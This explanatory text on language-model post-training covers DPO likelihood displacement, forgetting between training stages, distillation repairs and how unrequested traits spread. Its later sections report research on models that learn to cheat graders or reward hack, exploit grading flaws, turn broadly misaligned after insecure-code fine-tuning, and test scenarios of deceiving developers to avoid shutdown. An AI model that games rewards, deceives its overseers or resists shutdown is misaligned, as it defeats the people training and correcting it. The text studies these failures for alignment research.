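DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its loss can fall while both responses in a pair become less likely and a third response becomes more likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls a fall in the preferred response's probability "likelihood displacement" and traces it to pairs whose two responses the model represents similarly.

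A small example shows how this can happen. A language model computes a raw score for each possible next token by taking the dot product of an internal vector for the context and a vector for the token. To raise the score of "No" relative to "Never", a training step moves the context vector in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never", which is (0, −2) here. The last two columns give the effect per unit of a very small step.

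| Token | Vector | Starting probability | Change in raw score | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (3, 1) | 0.85 | −2 | −0.2 |
| Never | (3, 3) | 0.05 | −6 | −4.2 |
| Yes | (−3, −1) | 0.10 | +2 | +3.8 |

"No" becomes more likely relative to "Never", as intended, but subtracting their vectors cancels the negative meaning they share, and the remaining direction favours "Yes". Razin and colleagues saw this in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model. When they trained it to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most.

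In one experiment, using DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. The model had written both responses in each pair, and in over 70% of the pairs both were refusals. Pairs drawn from a range of other models, with labels from human raters, did not cause the drop. Similarity within a pair therefore matters more than who wrote it. Pairs from other sources can still cause displacement if they are similar enough, as happened with the most similar pairs in the UltraFeedback dataset.

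Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses raised the refusal rate above its starting level instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusals fell again with larger shares, so this remedy discards most of the data. Adding an SFT term that directly raises the preferred response's probability also increased refusals, but by less. In mathematics, where few responses are correct, probability lost by the preferred response can easily move to a wrong answer. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO made mathematical reasoning worse.

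Other fixes change the loss. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) traces the problem to the rejected response, because its falling probability affects the DPO loss more than the preferred response's probability does. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) proposes SquaredPO, which strengthens the pull towards the reference model as a preferred response becomes less likely. Under DPO, 99.63% of the preferred responses that became less likely during the first pass through the data kept becoming less likely in each of the next three passes, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO.

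## Later stages that undo earlier ones

A training stage can change any behaviour that depends on the parameters it updates, but its loss or reward is computed only on its own prompts. Suppose one stage teaches a model to multiply and the next trains it to handle refund requests. The effect on multiplication depends on how well the gradients of the two losses align, as in the bound on forgetting from the section on pretraining and mid-training. If they conflict, multiplication gets worse, and nothing in the refund stage corrects it. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The model keeps what it learned earlier where the gradients don't conflict, or where developers protect it by mixing in earlier data or penalising movement away from an earlier checkpoint.

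*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) treats the old and new behaviour as two separate clusters of responses. If SFT uses only new data, the best-scoring model gives the old cluster no probability. If a share λ of the data shows the old behaviour, the best-scoring model gives that cluster probability λ. Reinforcement learning with a reverse KL objective can keep the old cluster without such data, but only because the paper assumes a target that already includes it.

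A KL penalty protects behaviour mainly on the prompts where developers compute it. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the divergence between the old and new policies on an earlier task's prompts limits how much reward the model can lose on that task. The usual penalty in GRPO covers only the current task's prompts. If a model learns multiplication and is then trained on refund requests, the penalty therefore protects its multiplication only if the two kinds of prompt are similar enough.

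OpenAI met this problem with InstructGPT in 2022. After reinforcement learning, the models did worse than GPT-3 on some tests of reading comprehension and on French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this cost an alignment tax. Strengthening the KL penalty lowered the reward without fully restoring the reading scores. They got better results by adding the pretraining target to the objective:

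J(π) = E_π[r(x, y)] − β D(π ‖ π_ref) + γ E_pretraining[ln π(text)]

Here γ sets the weight of the pretraining text. The extra term reversed most of the losses, and labellers liked the responses about as much as before.

### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use. The study trained some models with SFT and others with GRPO without a KL penalty, using dozens of settings, and tested all the models on six unrelated benchmarks. Among models with similar accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models' benchmark scores had barely fallen, while the SFT models' scores had fallen much more, especially after training on mathematics.

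They attribute the difference to how far fine-tuning moves the policy, measured as the average KL divergence from the starting policy to the fine-tuned one on the new task's prompts. Many policies can solve the same task. Reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the starting policy because it reweights responses the model already gives, while SFT moves the policy towards whatever the demonstrations contain.

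Suppose two policies trained from the mid-trained model in the running example both answer 408 in 98% of cases. One keeps the original ratio of worked solutions to bare answers, and its divergence is 1.08. The other learned only from worked solutions and gives them 97% of the time, and its divergence is 1.92. Reinforcement learning without a penalty does not keep the ratio exactly, but under the simplified update rule from earlier sections it still ends at a divergence of about 1.1.

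To test the explanation, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, counting any digit of the right parity as correct, and measured how much it forgot about pictures of clothing. A curve based on the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in this test and 71% in the language models. They also ran SFT on the correct digit labels closest to the starting model's predictions. The network trained this way forgot even less than with reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning's advantage comes from the distribution the model learns and not from the algorithm.

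Later measurements found a weaker link between divergence and forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also observed less forgetting with GRPO, but the correlation across its models, methods and datasets was 0.52, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that larger divergence came with more forgetting on one dataset and often with less on another, though each correlation used only six results. Piskorz and colleagues' controlled study of distillation found that the learning rate affected forgetting far more than whether the student or the teacher wrote the text. Divergence on the new task is a convenient warning sign because measuring it requires no old data, but it cannot replace tests of the old abilities.

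### Interference between stages

Reinforcement learning stages can also undo one another. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe such conflicts in training a 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA model. Training on instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, could lower scores on ArenaHard, which compares chat responses. Training on human preferences afterwards had little effect on instruction following, so they put the instruction stage first. The preference stage had to exclude responses without reasoning, because including them reduced instruction following too much for it to recover fully.

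Some training against verifiable answers also shortened the model's reasoning and made its output less varied, which could hurt its performance in mathematics. Multiple-choice science questions, tool calls and structured output could be combined in one stage without training on one reducing performance on the others. The best order depends on the model. The previous Nemotron-Cascade used a different order, and the team attributes the change to better SFT data and more complex tasks.

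Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ACLArena*, tracked forgetting more systematically. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics, then search, then e-commerce tasks with up to fifteen tools, then instruction following. The table gives percentage scores on one test for each ability.

| Checkpoint | Mathematics | Search | E-commerce | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5 | 13.3 | 3.5 | 46.0 |
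| After mathematics | 25.8 | 22.0 | 2.3 | 43.3 |
| After search | 23.3 | 45.2 | 2.0 | 39.8 |
| After e-commerce | 6.0 | 14.6 | 34.0 | 41.3 |
| After instructions | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |

Search training reduced mathematics performance only slightly, whereas e-commerce training wiped out nearly all the earlier gains in mathematics and search. Both stages began with SFT and continued with reinforcement learning, so the presence of SFT does not explain why e-commerce training did so much more damage.

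The last stage, instruction training, contained no search tasks but raised the search score from 14.6% to 33.5%. Some of this gain may be a direct benefit of that training, which also raised the base model's search score from 13.3% to 26.4%. The size of the recovery still suggests that e-commerce training had partly suppressed the skill without erasing it. When the team scored the mathematics checkpoint's responses with each later checkpoint, most token predictions had not changed, and the changes were concentrated at the few positions where the mathematics checkpoint had been uncertain.

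### Distilling from earlier checkpoints

*GLM-5* (2026), from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes a repair at the end of training. The developers removed the KL penalty from the reasoning stage to speed up learning. After the last of the three reinforcement learning stages (reasoning, agent tasks and general use), they use on-policy distillation to recover lost skills:

1. They keep the final checkpoints of earlier stages as teachers, including those from SFT, reasoning and general training.
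2. They draw prompts from the reinforcement learning sets that go with these teachers and mix them in chosen proportions.
3. The current model writes one response to each prompt.
4. The teacher for that prompt scores each token by the usual log-ratio of on-policy distillation.
5. An update in the style of GRPO uses these scores as advantages.

The target now combines behaviour from the model's own earlier checkpoints. The ideal student matches the reasoning checkpoint on mathematics prompts from the reasoning set and the general checkpoint on prompts from the general set. If the student starts from the general checkpoint, its scores on the general prompts begin at zero, and the teacher mainly keeps it from drifting. Because the scores do not depend on comparing responses, one response per prompt is enough, whereas the reasoning stage used 32.

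The GLM-5 team describes this stage but doesn't report scores from before and after it. *ACLArena* runs a controlled test of a similar repair, using the four stage checkpoints as teachers and the last one as the starting student. It also tests two other methods, SFT on filtered responses from four separately trained specialists and averaging the parameters of the stage checkpoints.

| Method | Mathematics | Search | E-commerce | Instructions |
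|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |
| On-policy distillation | 21.3 | 45.2 | 27.7 | 84.6 |
| SFT on specialists' responses | 22.3 | 48.3 | 22.3 | 53.6 |
| Averaged parameters | 14.8 | 39.0 | 11.8 | 74.6 |
| Separate adapters for each task | 21.0 | 49.7 | 32.9 | 85.0 |

Distillation restored most of the lost mathematics and all of the lost search ability, but lowered e-commerce performance by about two points. Training with reverse KL alone had collapsed on search, so the team added a forward KL term at tokens where the teacher was uncertain, so that the student would keep several plausible searches open. The method in the last row avoids much of the conflict by giving each task its own small set of added parameters and routing prompts among them.

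Training meant to restore a lost skill can also cause forgetting. Distilling only the search checkpoint into the e-commerce checkpoint raised the search score from 14.6% to 48.4% but lowered the e-commerce score from 34.0% to 15.8%. This stage had no e-commerce teacher, so it trained the model towards search alone.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* placed distillation between reinforcement learning stages and used three teachers. The mathematics teacher was the SFT checkpoint, so on those prompts the target was the model's behaviour before any reinforcement learning. The second teacher came from preference training applied directly to the SFT checkpoint, and the third came from the instruction and mixed-task stages. The paper reports that 52 steps of distillation raised the model's ArenaHard score on difficult prompts from 71.5 to 85.5 and on creative writing from 40.6 to 71.0. Preference training from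 the same starting point took 160 steps to reach 80.7 and 71.2. These step counts exclude the training of the teachers, one of which was also produced by preference training.

### Distilling from separate specialists

Developers can also avoid training one model on every domain in turn. In *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, separately trained teachers cover search, coding, tool use, mathematics, general reasoning and safety. The student writes responses to prompts from all these domains, and the teacher for each prompt's domain scores the tokens in the response. The student's own starting checkpoint can also serve as a teacher, as can models trained only with SFT.

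By default, the developers add an advantage based on the outcome, such as a correct answer, to the teacher's score. The student's target is then no longer just the teacher. If q is the teacher's distribution, r is a plain reward and α is its weight, the best student is

π(y | x) ∝ q(y | x) exp(α r(x, y))

This is the formula for reinforcement learning under a KL penalty, with the teacher as the reference model. In the running example, the teacher gave the right answer 91% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and α = 1, the target probability of the right answer rises to 96.5%.

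The table gives some of the reported scores. "Self" means that no other teacher beat the starting student.

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard, difficult prompts | 50.0 | 50.0 (self) | 54.1 |
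| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 (self) | 86.2 |

The student scored higher than its best teacher on eight of the 12 tests, but it gained less than a third of the BrowseComp teacher's lead and lost 3.9 points in creative writing. The developers' claim that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance across all domains is therefore too strong.

In *DeepSeek-V4*, each specialist goes through SFT and then GRPO in its own domain. The student then minimises a weighted sum of reverse KL divergences:

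L = Σ wᵢ D(π ‖ qᵢ)

If every teacher scored every prompt and the weights added up to 1, the best student would be a weighted geometric average of the teachers. If the arithmetic specialist and the mid-trained model had equal weight, for example, the target would answer "What is 17 × 24?" correctly 79% of the time, compared with 91% for the specialist alone. The developers instead intend the student to learn each task from the relevant expert, so the target on a mathematics prompt is the mathematics expert's distribution.

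They compare the two models' probabilities over the whole vocabulary, because scoring only the sampled token gave noisy gradients and often made training unstable. Storing more than 100,000 probabilities for every token from every teacher would take too much space, so they store each teacher's last internal state and recompute the probabilities when needed.

Other developers vary the loss and the choice of teachers. *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes four teachers, with routing among them by task category. Its forward KL loss covers the teacher's 32 most probable tokens and groups all other tokens together. According to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), MiMo-V2.5 includes a frozen snapshot of the student among its teachers, to limit drift on prompts where the others would push the student towards unfamiliar behaviour. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that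 NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra used more than ten specialised teachers, and that the teachers in such pipelines are usually the same size as the student and differ mainly in their specialised training.

### How well the repairs generalise

Routing defines a target only for the prompts that developers include. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined performance on other prompts in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*. They trained three copies of Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on different mathematics datasets, then used each as a teacher and distilled it into a student, a fresh copy of the starting model. On two easier tests, the students reached 97% of their teachers' average score. On three harder tests, the students scored 8.6 points below the starting model and the teachers scored 11.4 points below it. Students with several teachers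 fell 11.2 points, while models trained with reinforcement learning on the same data mixtures fell 15.7.

The grouping of tests exaggerates the teachers' decline. A test counted as outside the training range if at least one teacher had lost 3% or more of the starting score on it, so some decline was certain. But forgetting also occurred when the teacher was Qwen3-32B, which was generally stronger than the starting model. Its students came within a point of its scores on the easier tests but ended 3.0 points below the starting model on the harder ones. When the training mix was 90% GSM8K and 10% more varied problems, the student beat the starting model on all five tests, so narrow prompts had caused at least part of the loss.

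Students were also weak at combining skills. One student learned programming and long-document reading from separate teachers and improved at both. But on questions about long pieces of code, it stayed at the starting model's 44%, while the teachers scored 50% and 58%. Most of these results come from students with 8 billion parameters. In a smaller preliminary test of single specialists on harder problems, the limitation was still not minor in a 235-billion-parameter model.

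The team had some success with a remedy similar to MiMo-V2.5's frozen snapshot. They added programming prompts on which the starting model was the teacher. The student's score on AIME 2025 rose from 60.8% to 67.5%, slightly above the starting model's, while its GSM8K score fell by 0.2 points.

On-policy distillation can also cause more forgetting than the reinforcement learning it replaces. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (*Denser ≠ Better*, 2026) studied self-distillation, in which the teacher is the same model with extra information in its prompt, such as feedback or a solution. They trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in sequence. After the first stage, self-distillation with fixed teacher parameters scored 56.4% on AIME, compared with 44.7% for GRPO. By the end, it scored 34.4% on AIME and 9.9% on tool use, where the starting model had scored 48.9%. A version that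 kept updating the teacher collapsed in the third stage. GRPO finished above the starting model in every category.

This shows that training on a model's own responses is not enough to prevent forgetting. It does not count directly against GLM-5's method, because the self-distillation teacher supplied a target for the new task but no teacher supplied targets for the old ones.

### Which teachers merge well

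Two specialists with the same score may not be equally useful as teachers. *Train4Merge* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared SFT and reinforcement learning teachers. All the teachers and their students started from the same checkpoint, Qwen3.5-9B. On phone-control tasks, the starting model succeeded 17.7% of the time, the SFT teacher 22.8% and the reinforcement learning teacher 23.4%. The SFT teacher's best student reached 19.9%, while the reinforcement learning teacher's best student reached 24.2%. Students of reinforcement learning teachers also did better in visual mathematics and in locating items on a screen, even though their teachers scored slightly lower than the SFT teachers.

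Students with three teachers averaged 60.0% when the teachers were trained with reinforcement learning and 59.0% when they were trained with SFT. Huang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning teachers are easier to imitate because their parameters have moved less from the shared starting point. The evidence is correlational, and the differences are small. The gap on phone-control tasks is 15 successes in 351 attempts, and the team used the test scores to choose each student's best checkpoint. MiMo's results do fit the pattern, since the BrowseComp teacher, whose lead transferred poorly, was an SFT model.

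Some developers combine skills without on-policy distillation. Microsoft AI fine-tuned MAI-Thinking-1 on specialists' filtered responses, and the developers of the largest K2-Horizon model merged parameters. The first Nemotron-Cascade went through reinforcement learning one domain at a time, with no distillation in between, and its later stages rarely harmed earlier skills. The team added distillation for the second version, after it expanded the range of training tasks and scores in some areas fell.

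## How unrequested traits carry over between stages

Training can also strengthen traits that no developer asked for. If reinforcement learning rewards a model for writing programs that pass tests, the model might succeed because it is careful, because it aims to please the user or because it works out what the grader checks. All three earn the same reward on the training tasks, but they lead to different behaviour where the tests are faulty or missing. When several characters or motives fit a stage's data equally well, the outcome depends largely on which one earlier stages made most likely. Such unrequested traits include the stances that fine-tuning gives a model, the preferences a student model picks up from its teacher and the reward-seeking that grew during o3's training.

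### Why the likelier of two equal behaviours gains

Suppose a model chooses among a few behaviours, and behaviour i has an unnormalised log-probability ηᵢ, a probability πᵢ and an average reward rᵢ. Following the policy gradient changes ηᵢ at the rate

dηᵢ/dt = πᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)

where r̄ is the average reward over everything the model does. The factor πᵢ appears because a behaviour affects training only when the model produces it. The other factor is the behaviour's advantage. If behaviours 1 and 2 both earn the highest reward, r\*, subtracting their two equations gives

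d/dt ln(π₁/π₂) = (r\* − r̄)(π₁ − π₂)

As long as the model still sometimes does anything worse, r\* is greater than r̄. So if behaviour 1 starts out more likely, its lead grows, and the larger lead makes the ratio grow further. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) proved this result in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. Geodesic, an AI safety research group in Cambridge, gives a shorter proof and calls the effect "rich-get-richer".

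This is why, in the running example, the worked solution ended up more likely than the bare "408" under an answer checker with no KL penalty. Their probabilities were 0.71 and 0.28 at 99% accuracy, and they become 0.89 and 0.11 if training continues to 99.9%. If the two starting probabilities had been swapped, the bare answer would have led by the same margin.

Chance also affects the outcome, because real training uses samples. In Geodesic's simulations with small batches and large updates, runs that started with the two best behaviours exactly equal produced very different results. Whichever behaviour came up more often in the first few batches gained a lead and tended to keep it.

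The starting point also matters when rewards differ. Geodesic considers a model that can solve 80% of its tasks honestly but could get full marks on all of them by cheating, so honest attempts earn 0.8 on average and cheating earns 1. If the model starts with a probability of 0.10 for honest attempts, 0.01 for cheating and 0.89 for failing, the average reward is 0.09. The rate at which η rises for each behaviour is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds that average. This is 0.10 × 0.71 = 0.071 for honesty and 0.01 × 0.91 = 0.009 for cheating, so honesty takes over first even though it earns less.

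Once the model has stopped failing, with honesty at 0.99 and cheating at 0.01, the average reward is 0.802. Honest attempts now score slightly below average, so cheating gains on them, though slowly while it is rare. If cheating is at 0.001 at this point, it takes about nine times as long to reach half of all responses. In this toy model, a good start only delays cheating, because the behaviour with the highest reward always becomes dominant eventually. A real run ends after a limited number of updates, so a long enough delay may be all a developer needs. Sampling makes the delay less certain. At a probability of 0.001, fewer than 1% of groups of eight responses include a cheat, but if one turns up early, the model can start learning it straight away.

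The same equations apply to motives. Suppose the model is a mixture of several fixed policies,

π(y | x) = Σ wᵢ πᵢ(y | x)

and training changes only the weights wᵢ. The expected reward is then Σ wᵢrᵢ, and each policy plays the part that a single behaviour played above. Geodesic simulated a mixture with one well-meaning motive and one harmful motive that acted identically on the training tasks but differently elsewhere. Whatever the starting balance between the two, success on the training tasks rose along the same curve. On new tasks, only the run in which the well-meaning motive had started ahead turned out well. A developer who watched the training reward could not have told the runs apart.

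### Two experiments on selection

Barzdukas and colleagues built such a mixture in a real network, Gemma 3 1B Instruct. They put one of two labels, "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", in front of the same multiple-choice science questions and wrote responses for two characters, Alice and Bob. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob does the reverse, and each begins by giving a name. After SFT on 1,500 of these responses, the model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half.

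The next stage was reinforcement learning on 480 questions, all with label A, which rewarded only correct answers. The model came to introduce itself as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under label A and fell from 0.40 to 0 under label B. The model could still answer the questions, which were identical under both labels, but under label B it had learned to be the character who refuses. The original Gemma model scored 0.65, so the gain under label A mostly restored what the model could do before SFT.

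Accuracy under label A fell short of the doubling expected when Alice's share doubled. The team attributes this to its testing method, which always took the most probable token and magnified small imbalances between the characters. In preliminary runs with ordinary sampling, accuracy doubled from 0.30 to 0.60.

The experiment shows that an earlier stage can tie two behaviours together so firmly that rewarding one brings out the other, even on prompts that never appear in the later stage. In this case, answering under one label was linked to refusing under the other only because the team trained that link in with SFT. Bob earned nothing under label A, so the experiment also confirms that training removes worse-scoring policies, but it doesn't test whether training favours the likelier of two equally good policies.

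Links can also arise without anyone planting them, since a trait that correlates with reward tends to become more common. The full Price equation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* separates this selection from a second effect. Let s be a score for some trait in a prompt and response, T its average over the model's responses, and ω the factor by which an update multiplies a response's probability. The new probabilities must add up to 1, so ω averages 1 under the old ones. The change in the trait's average is therefore

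ΔT = E[ω s_new] − E[s_old] = Cov(ω, s_old) + E[ω (s_new − s_old)]

The covariance term measures selection. The last term is zero for any trait visible in the text, because a flattering response is equally flattering whichever checkpoint wrote it, but it matters for traits inside the network. When the team trained a 2-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, selection raised the average level of one internal feature by about 0.10 in the first three updates of one run. Over the same updates, changes in how the network represented the text lowered that average by 0.14, so the feature declined overall.

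In the experiment on visible behaviour, the team trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on arithmetic questions with four options. Except in a control run, each training prompt included a hint from the user, such as "My guess is B". The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. After 100 updates, the team tested the models on 512 questions with wrong hints. They measured how much more often a model chose a wrong option when the hint suggested it than when the hint suggested a different wrong option.

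Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. Hints had almost no effect by the end on models trained with less accurate hints or none. The sum of the covariances matched the measured change to within 0.033 in every condition. This is expected because the equation is an identity and computing it requires the checkpoint from after each update. The equation can therefore account for changes only after they have happened.

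The paper describes following hints as a trait the reward did not target. In a sense the reward did favour it, because copying a hint that is right 75% of the time earns an average reward of 0.75, which is more than a weak model may earn by calculating. With four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a random guess, which fits the lack of any effect at that accuracy. The result is still a warning that training with a correct grader can produce bad habits, since wrong answers were never rewarded and the model still learned a habit that made it wrong almost every time the user was.

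### The persona selection model

The toy models take a set of policies as given. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes where such policies come from. To predict stories, speeches and forum threads, a base model has to learn how people, fictional characters and AI systems of many kinds behave. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. The three researchers, who work at Anthropic, credit the idea to earlier writers.

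On this account, training on an example makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would give that response to that prompt. The strictest version treats each example as evidence about the assistant's character and applies Bayes' rule. The table does this for insecure code that nobody requested, using invented values for the starting probabilities and for each character's chance of writing such code.

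| Character | Probability at the start | Chance of writing insecure code unasked | After one example | After two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 1% | 39% | 3% |
| Careless | 9% | 10% | 39% | 26% |
| Malicious | 1% | 50% | 22% | 72% |

The malicious character starts out very unlikely, but it explains the examples best. Once it dominates, its other traits appear in responses to prompts unrelated to code.

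Marks and colleagues draw on three kinds of evidence, one of which is how training generalises. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to act as Pangolin, the model responded in German, even though it had not been trained on any German replies. Another kind is behaviour that developers had no apparent reason to encourage in post-training. For example, Claude models sometimes refer to "our ancestors" when explaining human biology. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, the model gave the goal as making paperclips, a stock example from stories about dangerous AI.

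The most direct evidence comes from the models' internal representations. Researchers at OpenAI found a feature in GPT-4o that strongly controlled whether fine-tuned versions misbehaved. Turning it up amplified the misbehaviour, and turning it down suppressed it. In pretraining documents, the same feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Other work found an internal direction, also present in base models, that separates assistant-like characters from others. Marks and colleagues point out that this evidence may be biased, because researchers will find more features left over from pretraining if those are easier to interpret than new ones.

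They are unsure how complete the account is and consider the strict Bayesian version somewhat too strong. Post-trained models contain some features that their base models lack. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message that offered it one of two tasks depending on a coin flip. When heads led to a task it preferred, the model gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. The base model usually gave the two outcomes nearly equal probabilities. A preference that belonged only to the assistant character should not affect text written in the user's voice, although the character's traits might affect everything the model writes.

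A trait could also come from how a model switches between characters. Suppose developers train a model to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a character who lies, or to switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the user is misled even though no character lies, and studying the assistant character would not reveal why. Marks and colleagues also expect that much more post-training could produce goals that belong to no character, though they did not notice the character-based account becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

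### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. The models then expressed wishes to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to programming, a result the researchers called emergent misalignment. Correlations within the training responses explain why models follow hints, but they cannot explain emergent misalignment, because none of the responses mentioned harming anyone. The persona selection model offers an explanation (see the table above), because someone who plants security flaws without being asked is more likely to be malicious. It also fits a more benign result, in which a model trained to use outdated bird names later said that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late 19th century.

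The insecure-code dataset was built to contain bad behaviour, but broad misalignment can also emerge from training meant to improve a model, if the grading contains an ordinary mistake. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues reported this in models that had learned to exploit grading flaws during reinforcement learning in realistic training environments.

Emergent misalignment can arise from harmless training data. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced it by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on answers expressing unusual tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Similar data expressing popular tastes had no such effect. They suggest that the model still associates the unusual answers with ill intent. That explanation would reconcile the result with the persona account, but without an independent measure of which characters a model associates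 with which answers, one can find a suitable character for almost any result after the fact.

### Inoculation prompting

If the harm comes from what a response implies about the character giving it, then changing the prompt should change what the model learns from the same response. Inoculation prompting applies this idea by adding an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted trait, then removing it after fine-tuning. In the Bayesian example, all three characters are about equally likely to write insecure code when the prompt requests it, so the examples barely change the probability of each character. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

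Tan and colleagues first tested the effect of requesting a trait in the training prompts on harmless traits. They rewrote answers to school mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on them. The model then used both Spanish and capitals on unrelated prompts. When every training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model afterwards answered in English but still often used capitals. An instruction about capitals instead suppressed the capitals but not the Spanish. In another dataset, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. When only the Spanish half included the Spanish instruction, the trained model never answered in Spanish. A model trained without the instruction did so about 60% of the time.

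They then used a single instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, cheating on tests and unusual tastes. This inoculation removed almost all of the broad misalignment for all three. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, so those trained on insecure code continued to write it.

Two further experiments show that the effect of an instruction depends on its meaning. In one, an instruction describing a model whose code often contains subtle errors prevented emergent misalignment, but a nearly identical instruction that left out the errors did not. In the other, researchers taught a smaller model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice uses capitals. Instructions that relied on these associations worked as inoculation only after the model had been taught them.

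Tan and colleagues explain that the examples are less surprising when the instruction already makes the trait likely, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. In a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Nevan Wichers and colleagues sketch a similar theory, which also reveals a drawback of the method. In a simplified version with invented numbers, suppose cheating is rewarded every time, and the model cheats 5% of the time by default and 90% of the time when prompted to cheat. Ordinary training then adds 95 points of cheating. With the instruction, training adds only 10 points, and if half of any change carries over to prompts without the instruction, the model ends up cheating 10% of the time on those prompts. Suppose the same training also raises correctness from 40% to 80%. If only half of that gain carries over, correctness without the instruction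 reaches 60%. The weaker the carry-over, the more of the wanted skill is lost. Similarly, inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also made it use capitals less, though this did not happen with Qwen2.5-7B.

Developers also have to know which trait to name. The trait can still return after training. The system prompt "You write insecure code" brought out broad misalignment in the inoculated models, although it contained no instruction to be broadly misaligned and had not appeared in training. Tan and colleagues have no explanation for this.

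### Shaping character before post-training

Adding documents about well-behaved AI to pretraining or mid-training is more ambitious than inoculation, because it changes the starting point for every later stage rather than what one of them teaches. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. For two of the models, about 1% of the text was synthetic articles, stories and lectures in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts either well or badly. They then gave the models scenarios with two options, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving a developer to avoid shutdown. The synthetic documents covered the situations in one set of scenarios but not in a second set.

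| Text about AI in training | Misaligned choices, covered situations | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Natural amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Natural amount plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Natural amount plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones. After identical SFT and DPO, and with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained with added good examples made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained with the natural amount of them. Adding the examples only in a final 1 billion tokens of training worked almost as well as adding about ten times as many throughout, with misalignment rates after post-training of 15.2% and 13.2% respectively. Average scores on seven tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 points when the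 examples were added.

The evidence that bad examples do lasting harm is weaker. Their effect did not extend to the second set of questions, and after post-training the model that had seen them behaved better than the one with the natural amount. Random choices would give 50%, so the comparison model's 45% may partly reflect a small model's lack of a clear tendency. Each version was trained only once, none went through reinforcement learning, and the good examples did not protect against emergent misalignment.

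OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tests the same kind of documents in a pipeline closer to a commercial one. The researchers took a pretrained model the size of o4-mini and trained one copy on 340 million tokens of the good examples, another on the same number of tokens of the bad ones, and a third on neither. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning, without safety training. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the copies still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were small.

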